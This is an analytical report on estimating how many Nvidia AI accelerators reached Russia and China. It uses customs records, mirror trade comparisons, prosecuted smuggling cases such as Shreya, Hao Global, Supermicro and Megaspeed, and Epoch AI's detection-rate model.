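A good shipment-level record makes the share and the price unnecessary. The best public example is a Bloomberg investigation, *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024). Using records from the trade-data companies ImportGenius and NBD, it found that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had sent 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The servers were worth about $300 million, and specifications available for 998 of them showed Nvidia H100s.

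Each XE9680 holds eight accelerators, so the 998 confirmed servers contained 7,984 H100s, and all 1,111 would have contained 8,888 accelerators. The other 113 servers are less certain because, as TechSpot notes, the same model can come with AMD's MI300X instead. An MI300X is about 1.3 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit operations. If all 904 chips in those servers were MI300Xs, the total would rise from 8,888 H100-equivalents to about 9,200, so the uncertainty over which chip they held hardly matters here. That maximum is about 15% above the confirmed minimum of 7,984.

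The declared value helps check whether the servers had their chips inside. Dividing $300 million by 1,111 gives $270,000 per server, the same as the 2023 estimate for a complete H100 machine. An empty chassis would have cost far less. An analyst who knew only the $300 million and divided it by $25,000 per H100 would have got 12,000 chips, 35% too many. Dividing by the server price per chip, about $34,000, gives 8,800.

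An official U.S. Treasury figure is too low to match Bloomberg's count. Three days after Bloomberg published, *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) announced sanctions on Shreya and put its technology shipments to Russia since 2023 at "tens of millions of dollars". At $270,000 per server, less than $100 million would buy at most about 370 servers, or about 3,000 chips. The Treasury did not explain its figure, and may have used records that ended earlier or covered only some of the goods. Bloomberg's count seems more reliable because it is based on the number of servers of a named model, and the price per server is plausible.

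The records show less about where the servers came from and what happened to them afterwards. Lin and colleagues found that shipping documents for at least 834 of them listed Malaysia as the country of origin. Indian import data for March to August showed 1,407 servers of the same model arriving from Malaysia, 296 more than Shreya sent on. Those 296 may have stayed in India, or left through another exporter or in a later month. To count India's stock, the analyst would add 1,407 × 8 = 11,256 chips as imports and subtract 8,888 as exports, leaving 2,368. For Russia's stock, the records show delivery to two trading companies but not who runs the servers now.

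Because Shreya's exports were legal in India, which takes no part in the American and European sanctions, the company had no obvious reason to hide the product's name from Indian customs. Someone smuggling the same servers into China would have a strong reason to hide it, so an analyst can't expect other cases to be this clear.

### Whose records are for sale

Bloomberg could follow the servers because India and Russia are among the countries whose customs records are for sale. ImportGenius lists both, along with the United States, Vietnam, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Kazakhstan, Turkey, Ukraine, Cameroon and much of Latin America, including Mexico. It does not list Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore or China. The Malaysian leg of the Shreya trade was visible only because India recorded the servers' arrival. If the same servers had gone from Taiwan to Malaysia and stayed there, an ImportGenius subscriber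 would have found no record of them.

Other companies cover somewhat different sets of countries. Descartes Datamyne's *Asia & Australasia Coverage* lists declarations with company names for only four Asian countries: India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. S&P Global's *Essential Supply Chain Intelligence Starts With Panjiva* reports 22 source countries, including Indonesia and the Philippines. Sayari (2025), a company that sells data to investigators, advertises over a billion trade records from more than 70 jurisdictions, mostly drawn from bills of lading, the documents carriers issue for cargo.

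The type of record matters as much as the country. Indian declarations can include a model number and a value. American ship manifests don't include the value, so the analyst can't run the price check that worked for Shreya. Their descriptions may not name the product either, because the disclosure law makes only "the general character of the cargo" public, as quoted in the appeals court's *Panjiva* decision.

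Vendors give conflicting accounts of whether Chinese trade data is available. Sayari and S&P Global both list China as a source, while ImportGenius wrote in its review of 2025 that China and Canada keep their trade data closed to the public. Both accounts could be true, since a vendor may hold Chinese records from earlier years or infer Chinese trade from other countries' records. Neither Sayari nor S&P Global says which years its Chinese records cover.

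Access to Chinese data has been shrinking. After a Chinese data law took effect in November 2021, Reuters reported that some Chinese providers had stopped giving ship-tracking data to foreign companies, even though the law had no specific rules on shipping. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) described Beijing as increasingly limiting access to business and economic data. Before relying on a vendor's Chinese records, an analyst should ask what the latest available month is, whether the records name the importer, and whether they come from Chinese customs or from China's trading partners. Without good answers to all three, it is safer to assume that current Chinese declarations are unavailable and to work from the totals.

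### Searching the records

Sayari's guide explains that users can search for shipments by product description, tariff code, buyer, supplier or pair of countries. The obvious first search is for a product name such as "XE9680" or "H100". This finds exporters that nobody would have thought to look up, such as a drug company, but it misses shipments whose descriptions don't name the product.

Many customs descriptions don't name the product. In the same announcement as Shreya, the Treasury sanctioned Afox, a Hong Kong company that had sent Russian contractors more than $100 million of goods, including "automatic data-processing machines". That is the tariff's term for computers, and it properly describes either a laptop or a server with eight H100s. If the full $100 million had been spent on H100 servers at $270,000 each, Afox would have delivered about 3,000 accelerators. The number could just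 as well be zero, and a search for product names would miss shipments described this way.

It is better to also search the whole tariff code and sort the results by value per unit. A "data-processing machine" declared at $270,000 is probably not an office computer, and the analyst can look up what else the seller and the buyer trade in. Sayari limits a download to 3,000 rows, so a busy code has to be split into searches covering a few days or weeks of records each. The code may also be a guess, because ImportGenius uses AI to assign HS codes to datasets that arrive without them, and a vague description gives the classifier little information.

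Company names need the same care because their spelling can vary between sources. Bloomberg called one of Shreya's Russian customers Main Chain, while *FAQ 1198* (2024), from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, spells what appears to be the same company "Mein Chein". An analyst who searches for only one spelling could miss shipments under the other, and one who combines Indian export records with Russian import records could count the same servers twice, once under each name. Matching on the date, the model and the number of units catches most of these duplicates.

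## Tracing chips through third countries

Indian customs recorded Shreya's servers both coming in and going out, so they did not distort India's count. But if a dealer in Malaysia imports 1,000 accelerators from Taiwan and sends them to China without declaring the export, Malaysia's count will be 1,000 too high and China's will be 1,000 too low. The world total will still be right, so checking it against Nvidia's sales won't reveal the mistake.

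Transshipment means moving goods to their destination through a third country, and it is common and often legal. Diversion means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the declared or licensed one. The two can look identical at the first border, so an analyst needs records from at least two countries to tell them apart.

### The mirror comparison

A declared shipment should appear twice, as an export in one country's statistics and as an import in another's. A mirror comparison sets the two side by side:

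*gap = log(exports to B recorded by A) − log(imports from A recorded by B)*

A gap of zero means that the two countries agree. A positive gap means that A recorded more goods leaving than B recorded arriving. Using logs lets the analyst compare gaps between products whose trade differs greatly in size. The steps are:

1. Choose a period of at least a quarter, and add up the four accelerator codes on each side, since the two countries may classify the same server differently.
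2. Add freight and insurance to the exporter's figure, so that it matches the importer's.
3. Take the log of each figure and subtract.
4. Convert any shortfall into chips, using the price per chip for that kind of hardware.

Suppose Taiwan records $2 billion of H100 servers going to Malaysia, and Malaysia records $1.5 billion arriving. If freight adds 1%, Malaysia should have recorded $2.02 billion. The gap in natural logs is log(2.02) − log(1.5), or about 0.30, so the freight-adjusted exports are 35% higher than the imports. At a server value of $34,000 per chip, the missing $520 million would be about 15,000 H100s.

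Most gaps have innocent causes. The exporter may declare a low internal price to its own subsidiary while the importer declares a market price. Goods that leave at the end of March may clear customs in April. Comparing totals over a longer period reduces this timing problem but doesn't remove it.

Hong Kong poses a harder problem because much of what it sends to China comes from somewhere else, and China is supposed to record such goods under the country that made them. If a Taiwanese server goes through Hong Kong to Shenzhen with accurate paperwork, Hong Kong records a re-export to China and China records an import from Taiwan. China's recorded imports from Hong Kong will then be one server lower than Hong Kong's total exports to China. Its recorded imports from Taiwan will be one server higher than Taiwan's exports to China, if Taiwan recorded Hong Kong as the destination. These two discrepancies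 cancel when an analyst adds up the figures for all three, but a smuggled server would leave a shortfall with no matching surplus.

A gap is therefore suspicious if it is positive, persists over time, and remains after counting neighbouring codes and re-exports. It is more suspicious if it opened soon after an export restriction took effect and there is no similar gap for comparable unrestricted goods.

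But the comparison covers only one border at a time. In the example of the Malaysian dealer, Taiwan and Malaysia both record the 1,000 chips correctly, so the gap between their figures is zero. Malaysia has no record of exporting the chips to China, and China has no record of importing them, so that gap is zero too. To catch this kind of diversion, the analyst has to compare Malaysia's net imports with the hardware in its data centres.

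### Missing imports in China

The best-known test of this method, Fisman and Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China in 1998 with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, using six-digit codes. Fisman and Wei expected importers to hide more of the goods that China taxed more heavily, so the gap between the two records should grow with the tax rate (tariff plus value-added tax). They used Hong Kong's separate figures for direct exports and dropped products that Hong Kong almost always re-exported from elsewhere. They also excluded products with missing data or inconsistent tax rates, which left 1,663 products.

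The gap rose by 3% with each extra percentage point of tax. It was smaller for products when similar products, in the same four-digit heading, were taxed more heavily. This suggests that importers were declaring heavily taxed goods as similar goods with a lower rate, which would inflate recorded imports of the lower-taxed goods. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for this relabelling, they found no evidence that importers under-reported total quantities.

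In 1996, for example, the highest and lowest tax rates within a four-digit furniture heading differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, that 64% difference shrank to about 3%.

The average gap across all products was negative, so an analyst looking only at the average would have concluded that nothing was missing. Fisman and Wei think Chinese customs had recorded some goods from other places as coming from Hong Kong, and the average did turn positive when they kept only the products with a higher share of direct exports. These errors did not undermine their main result because customs had no reason to make more of them with highly taxed goods.

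The method is harder to apply to chips. Accelerators fall under only a few customs codes, which they share with unrestricted goods, so there aren't hundreds of products to compare. Hong Kong's exporters also had little reason to misreport their goods, because China collected the tax, whereas a smuggler evading American export controls may need false papers at both ends. The gap between the two sets of records can then be zero even when chips are being smuggled.

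The route can still be informative. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2007), in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, found that the share of China-bound goods passing through Hong Kong rose with the Chinese tariff, although the detour brought no legal tax advantage. If accelerator trade suddenly shifts towards a new intermediary after a restriction, that shift deserves attention for the same reason, even if the figures recorded at every border agree.

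### Taiwan and Malaysia in early 2025

Such a shift seemed to appear in the spring of 2025, when Taiwan's recorded exports of computer hardware to Malaysia jumped. The published figures cover nearly the same trade but don't match. The main ones come from Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* (2025), TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) and Beven's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* (The Economist).

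| Source | Goods, as described | Code | Period | Value | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Computer systems | Apparently 8471.80 | March 2025 | $1.874 billion | $402 million in March 2024 |
| TrendForce | Computer systems | Apparently all of 8471 | March 2025 | $2.401 billion | $161 million in March 2024 |
| TrendForce | GPUs | Not stated | April 2025 | $2.74 billion | Not stated |
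| TrendForce | GPUs | Not stated | January to April 2025 | $6.45 billion | $4.877 billion in all of 2024 |
| Beven | GPUs | Not stated | January to March 2025 | $3.6 billion | "Nearly" matched by this quarter, for all of 2024 |

All of these figures seem to come from Taiwan's export records, even those headlined as Malaysian imports, so they can't be used as both sides of a mirror comparison.

Some of these figures are consistent with each other. Subtracting April from TrendForce's four-month total leaves $3.71 billion for the first quarter, within about 3% of Beven's figure. Beven also puts March at almost $2 billion, close to the $1.874 billion in Tom's Hardware. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, who noticed the March surge, identified the code as 8471.80, so the "GPU" series probably uses that code too. If so, "GPU" is an interpretation, because the code also covers sound and network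 cards, though these are unlikely to explain a sudden jump of more than a billion dollars. American customs places servers under 8471.50, so an analyst who followed American practice would have missed the surge.

The two March figures for "computer systems" are harder to reconcile. Although 8471.80 belongs to heading 8471, the $1.874 billion can't be part of the $2.401 billion, because the part would then have been worth $402 million a year earlier and the whole only $161 million. At least one figure must cover a different month or a different set of codes, or contain an error. The series also differ for 2024, with one giving $3.6 billion and the other $4.877 billion. Until someone retrieves the original tables, it is better to follow one series over time than to combine them.

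Malaysia's import data offer a rough check on these figures. According to the Department of Statistics Malaysia, the country's imports fell 2.8% in March from a year earlier, to RM112.6 billion. WTO Center's *Malaysia's exports up in March ahead of US tariffs* reported that imports of capital goods, which probably include servers, fell 19.2%. Yet based on the Tom's Hardware figures, computer imports from Taiwan alone should have risen by about $1.5 billion, or RM6.5 billion.

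Late customs clearance could explain the March discrepancy. The figures in the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin* (2025) imply that imports rose by about RM21 billion in April, more than enough to include shipments delayed from March. Imports of other capital goods may also have fallen in March. The proper test would compare Taiwan's figures with Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan, under the same codes, for the whole half-year.

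Even if the trade records agreed perfectly, they would not show where the hardware went next. Heim suggested that buyers might be rushing to beat an American export rule due on 15 May, or that Malaysia might be processing the goods before sending them elsewhere. Malaysia may also have been filling its data centres. In early 2021 the southern state of Johor had only 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity, including unfinished and proposed sites. Beven reports that this figure had passed 1,500 megawatts by 2024.

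A power estimate can test this last explanation. In an article discussed below, Erich Grunewald estimates that $2.5 billion of AI servers need over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, the $6.45 billion of hardware would need about 260 megawatts. Johor had planned enough capacity for that, but the estimate should be compared with the capacity already running when the servers arrived. Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia rose 89.6% over the whole of 2025, according to ING's *Taiwan's trade surplus nearly doubled in 2025 amid AI-driven demand*, so a brief rush before the May deadline is probably not the full explanation.

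### Why Nvidia's accounts don't settle it

TrendForce calculated that $5.33 billion of Malaysian imports from February to April equaled 13% of the $43 billion in revenue Nvidia forecast for the same quarter (the division gives about 12%). The comparison gives a sense of scale, but Nvidia's revenue by country can't confirm it, because Nvidia assigned sales to where it billed the customer.

Nvidia's sales to Singapore show how misleading billing records can be. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported that Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers there, while chips shipped to Singapore made up less than 1% of its revenue. A company may have its purchasing office in Singapore and its data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia also sells many chips to server makers, so the billing record may name a manufacturer instead of the eventual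 owner. The Malaysian import value covers whole servers, not just the chips in them.

The same article describes a fraud investigation into Dell and Supermicro servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, said the servers might contain restricted Nvidia chips, but that his government did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help.

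### Megaspeed

Megaspeed's imports provide a much larger test of whether import records can be matched with installed hardware. The Singapore-based company, which split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg obtained the records from the vendor Big Trade Data, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

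The choice of data vendor affected the total. Two months earlier, The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* had used ImportGenius to trace nearly $2 billion of purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, less than half of Bloomberg's total. ImportGenius doesn't list Malaysia among its sources, but it evidently has some information on Malaysian purchases.

The import figures imply a plausible price of about $33,800 per GPU, almost the same as for Shreya's H100 servers. One batch of 17,544 GB300 chips that arrived in Malaysia in November 2025 was worth $787 million, or about $44,900 per chip. That is $3.2 million for every 72 chips, close to the price of a complete rack of the previous model.

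Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the request of the US government. It found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026). *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc 2026) instead reports that Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If so, inspectors may have worked from an incomplete sales list and never looked for the remaining chips.

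There are other innocent readings:

- Megaspeed may have stored hardware while it waited for space or power. More than half of the imported GPUs were Blackwells, and Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of those in data centres. But Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses.
- The November batch may have arrived too late for the audit. It would account for about a third of the shortfall.
- If Megaspeed moved servers from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries would have recorded them as imports. Anyone adding up the two sets of records has to remove these transfers.

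Nvidia denies that any chips were diverted. It later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". The warehouse explanation would be much more convincing if Nvidia had published how many chips it found there. Nvidia had also told US officials that its staff visited eight data-centre operators, but according to Stanciuc, two of them denied having any of Megaspeed's servers.

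Nvidia's account of its sales is also hard to reconcile with the records. The company says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, five months before the GB300s arrived. A server maker or reseller might have supplied them from existing stock. But in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told it did not.

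None of this shows that the missing chips are in China. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) notes that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

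The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore is still examining whether the company broke local law, but found no basis for prosecuting its former chief executive, Alice Huang (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)). Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) later carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. The report is evidence that restricted chips reached China, but Huang's link to the data centre does not establish that they came from Megaspeed.

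Serial numbers could establish where the disputed chips are. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm publishes a list of serial numbers and locations, investigators could match it with the manufacturers' shipping records. Until then, an analyst should count the disputed chips in China as a range from zero to 50,000, and subtract the same number from the Southeast Asian count. If all 50,000 were Blackwells, their computing power would be about 125,000 H100-equivalents, at 2.5 each.

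### Shipments that name the chips

Some records show the onward journey directly. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs in Southeast Asian trade data that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. The average was $268,000 per shipment, roughly the price of one H100 server.

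C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records. An earlier investigation by All Eyes on Wagner, a research group, used a similar approach and found six shipments worth $642,060. One Vietnamese company had sent A100s to a Hong Kong firm in consignments of eight and sixteen. A Malaysian freight company had declared a "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand and the H100 is a data-centre chip. The description may have been meant to disguise the shipment, but it still contained the word the researchers were looking for.

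In the same study, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained around 440 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than a thousand times as many.

The two figures are compatible, because a search for product names misses vaguely described goods, and smuggled chips may have no export record at all. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. But an analyst can't reliably scale $13.4 million up to a national total, because nobody knows what share of smugglers declare the chips by name. The study is more useful for identifying routes and companies, whose other shipments the analyst can then examine. C4ADS had done this before with a Vietnamese company that imported servers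 from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips and sent similar hardware on.

### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips by renting servers that stay abroad. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba, among others, and Beven reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has leased capacity in Johor. Grunewald explains that this is generally legal under American rules if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. Megaspeed's ownership therefore affects whether its business is legal, but not where the chips are.

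In one reported case, Chinese engineers took their data to chips abroad, so customs could have recorded at most some hard drives. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, intending to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home.

For a count of accelerators inside each state's borders, the treatment is straightforward:

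| What happens to a chip imported by Malaysia | Malaysia's count from customs records | Is the chip in China? | Can a Chinese firm use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian firm uses it in Malaysia | Correct | No | No |
| A Chinese firm rents it in Malaysia | Correct | No | Yes |
| The owner sends it to China and declares the export | Correct once the analyst subtracts exports | Yes | Yes |
| The owner sends it to China without declaring the export | One too high | Yes, but absent from China's import records | Yes |

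The second row is the one people most often confuse with smuggling. Adding a chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia to China's stock would count it twice. But an analyst estimating how much computing power Chinese companies can use has to include it, in a separate total. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, a broader measure than the number of chips on Chinese soil.

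Trade records are little help in counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A rental contract can begin or end without anything crossing a border, and an operator can rent the same server to a Malaysian bank one month and a Chinese AI company the next. The analyst needs cloud contracts, company accounts or the operators' customer records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. In February 2026 Congress was considering a bill to restrict it. If such restrictions made renting harder, some of that demand could move to smuggled chips, and China's physical stock would rise without its companies gaining computing power overall.

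## Correcting for mislabelled and undeclared chips

A smuggled accelerator may still appear in customs data under a false description, code, value or destination. Mislabelling means knowingly declaring any of these falsely, so it excludes honest disputes over the right code. How far it distorts a count depends on which entry is false and on whether the analyst uses published totals or individual shipment records.

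Suppose an exporter sends 125 servers containing 1,000 H100s, worth about $34 million:

| False entry | Error using published totals | Error using shipment records | What may expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | None, if the code and value are true | A search for product names misses all 1,000 | Price per kilogram, the partner's description |
| Code | 1,000 too low | 1,000 too low, unless the search covers other codes | The partner's code, price per kilogram |
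| Value, declared at half | 500 too low | None, if the record gives the model and number of servers | The partner's value, payment records |
| Destination | 1,000 too high for the declared country and 1,000 too low for the real one | The same | Installed inventory, payment records |
| No declaration | 1,000 too low | 1,000 too low | The partner's declaration, the seller's records |

Weight is a useful check because carriers need it for loading and pricing, so it is probably roughly accurate even when the description is false. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $270,000 it is worth about $2,100 per kilogram. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, relays accounts from Chinese sellers of chips labelled as tea or toys. Tea rarely costs $2,100 per kilogram,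 so a shipment declared as tea at that value is suspect. The check is weaker if the description names other electronics, since a smartphone can be worth as much by weight, and it fails if the declared value is also false.

In published totals, the price per kilogram reveals only large mislabelled shipments. If a country imports 100 tonnes of adapters a month at $50 per kilogram, ten mislabelled servers would raise the average to about $76. A single server would raise it to less than $53, a change that could easily be ordinary variation.

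The partner's declaration can help because the two sides may have different reasons to lie. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so a Chinese importer might describe a server truthfully even though the exporter did not. But outsiders can rarely see those declarations, and China's published totals don't distinguish smuggled servers from others. An analyst who converts those totals into chip counts and then adds an estimate of smuggling could count some servers twice.

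### What customs data contained in the prosecuted cases

Court records show false declarations most clearly, although many of the facts in them are still allegations. The main facts in the Hao Global case are admissions, because Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and falsified both the nature of the goods and their recipients.

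The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Fanyue Gong, an alleged participant, alleges that export filings described GPUs as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". A contactor is an electrical switch, and a controller for one would normally fall outside all four accelerator codes. The shipments were therefore recorded in the official export system, but a search for "H100" would have missed them, and a search of the usual codes might have too.

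Investigators found the goods through a tip in May 2025 about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. Delivery orders there typically gave only the number of pallets, their weight and dimensions. Shipping records helped investigators show that other GPUs bought by Hsu had passed through Singapore and Malaysia to China, and bank records showed more than $50 million arriving from China. So the records were good evidence for reconstructing a route once investigators knew which shipments to examine.

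Payments can expose a false destination in other cases too. The Department of Justice alleges that ALX Solutions, another exporter, received no money from the companies in Singapore and Malaysia to which it supposedly sent goods, and that firms in Hong Kong and China paid it instead.

The $160 million is a poor measure of how many chips reached China. The Wire China reports that Hsu first bought 60 H100 baseboards, each connecting up to eight GPUs, for $10.8 million, or $22,500 per GPU if every baseboard was full. At that price, $160 million would buy about 7,100 chips, close to the roughly 7,000 in the plea agreement. But federal agents intercepted some of the shipments, and Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China, about a quarter of the number that $160 million would buy.

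Gong and a second man, Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial. The court had set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

The Florida case also includes both completed and failed exports, all of them alleged. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four defendants who allegedly used a Tampa company, Janford Realtor, to send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, of ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s, so only the 400 A100s belong in a count of China's stock.

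Prosecutions over failed deals should add nothing to the count. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes three people accused of ordering 750 servers for $170 million, most of them with restricted chips, and later ordering another 500. Both deals failed, the first because of a company's compliance checks.

### The Supermicro case

In the largest case, the early declarations may have described the goods themselves accurately. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian firm called "Company-1" bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan,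 then to Company-1, then to China.

Customs data on the first two legs could have shown real servers with the right code and a normal price. A price check or a mirror comparison would then have found nothing wrong, because the false claim was that Company-1 would use the servers itself.

An inventory check is more promising, but counting boxes and serial-number labels is not enough. Inspectors need to see the machines running and get each chip to identify itself electronically. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes the manufacturer's compliance team halting shipments and starting audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Prosecutors allege that auditors were shown thousands of non-working replicas, some of which later reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection.

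Comparing a buyer's power supply with the power its servers need would offer another check. Grunewald estimates that Company-1's servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use what it bought, and this comparison could have shown that without a physical inspection.

The amount that reached China is less certain than the amount Company-1 bought. Prosecutors give a figure for only one period, from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. They also allege that most of Company-1's servers eventually went there, which would mean at least $1.25 billion worth.

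Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes the scheme's existence much harder to dispute, but it doesn't establish that all $2.5 billion of servers went to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in March.

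In another case, which came to light this autumn, a California tech CEO was arrested in connection with $300 million of servers allegedly smuggled to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven people charged and two guilty pleas by 30 November. The total seems to combine $510 million from Supermicro, $160 million from Hao Global, $300 million from the California case and $3.9 million from Florida. If so, the two pleas are Hsu's and Sun's, and none of the Florida defendants had pleaded guilty by then. The $974 million also could not be used to count chips in China, because it would include goods that agents intercepted, leave out most of Company-1's purchases, and value the Florida exports by bank transfers.

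### From known cases to a total

Prosecutors and journalists can't have found every smuggled chip, so the total has to be estimated with a model. The most detailed model is Epoch AI's, from April 2026, which estimates the total in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains, and the resale estimate starts from dealers in China. Epoch AI repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input to produce a range of possible totals.

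The diversion estimate begins with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten others | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the computing power, and both figures are uncertain. The Megaspeed figure covers the disputed chips that Nvidia says it has since located, so the correct count for China could be zero. The Supermicro figure seems too high. Dividing $2.5 billion by 80,000 chips gives $31,250 per chip, which is less than the $34,000 per chip for a complete H100 server, even though Epoch AI assumes that half of these chips were the more expensive B200s. With typical prices for both chips and $75,000 for the rest of each eight-chip server, the average would be about $40,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would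 have bought about 62,500 chips, or 110,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI allows for much of this doubt. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, and between zero and 50,000 Megaspeed chips, went to China. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, with a median accuracy of 80%. The final step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled computing power that has come to light:

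*total smuggled = known cases after discounts ÷ detection rate*

The median detection rate is about 25%, and the median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents for the known cases after discounts, less than half of the original tally.

### How much depends on the detection rate

Epoch AI gives the 90% range for the detection rate as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. Holding everything else constant shows how much this matters:

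| Detection rate | Total, using discounted cases | Total, taking every allegation at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 530,000 | 1.1 million |
| 33% | 400,000 | 850,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 | 350,000 |

Raising the rate from 10% to 80% divides the total by eight. At 10%, smuggling would have brought China more computing power than legal imports and domestic production combined, and at 80%, about a seventh as much.

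The evidence for a 25% detection rate is thin. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that chip smuggling also involves financial deception and that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals. These seem better comparisons than drug seizures, where officers may intercept one load and learn little about the others. But tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they normally miss by auditing a random sample of returns, and nobody has done this for AI chip sales.

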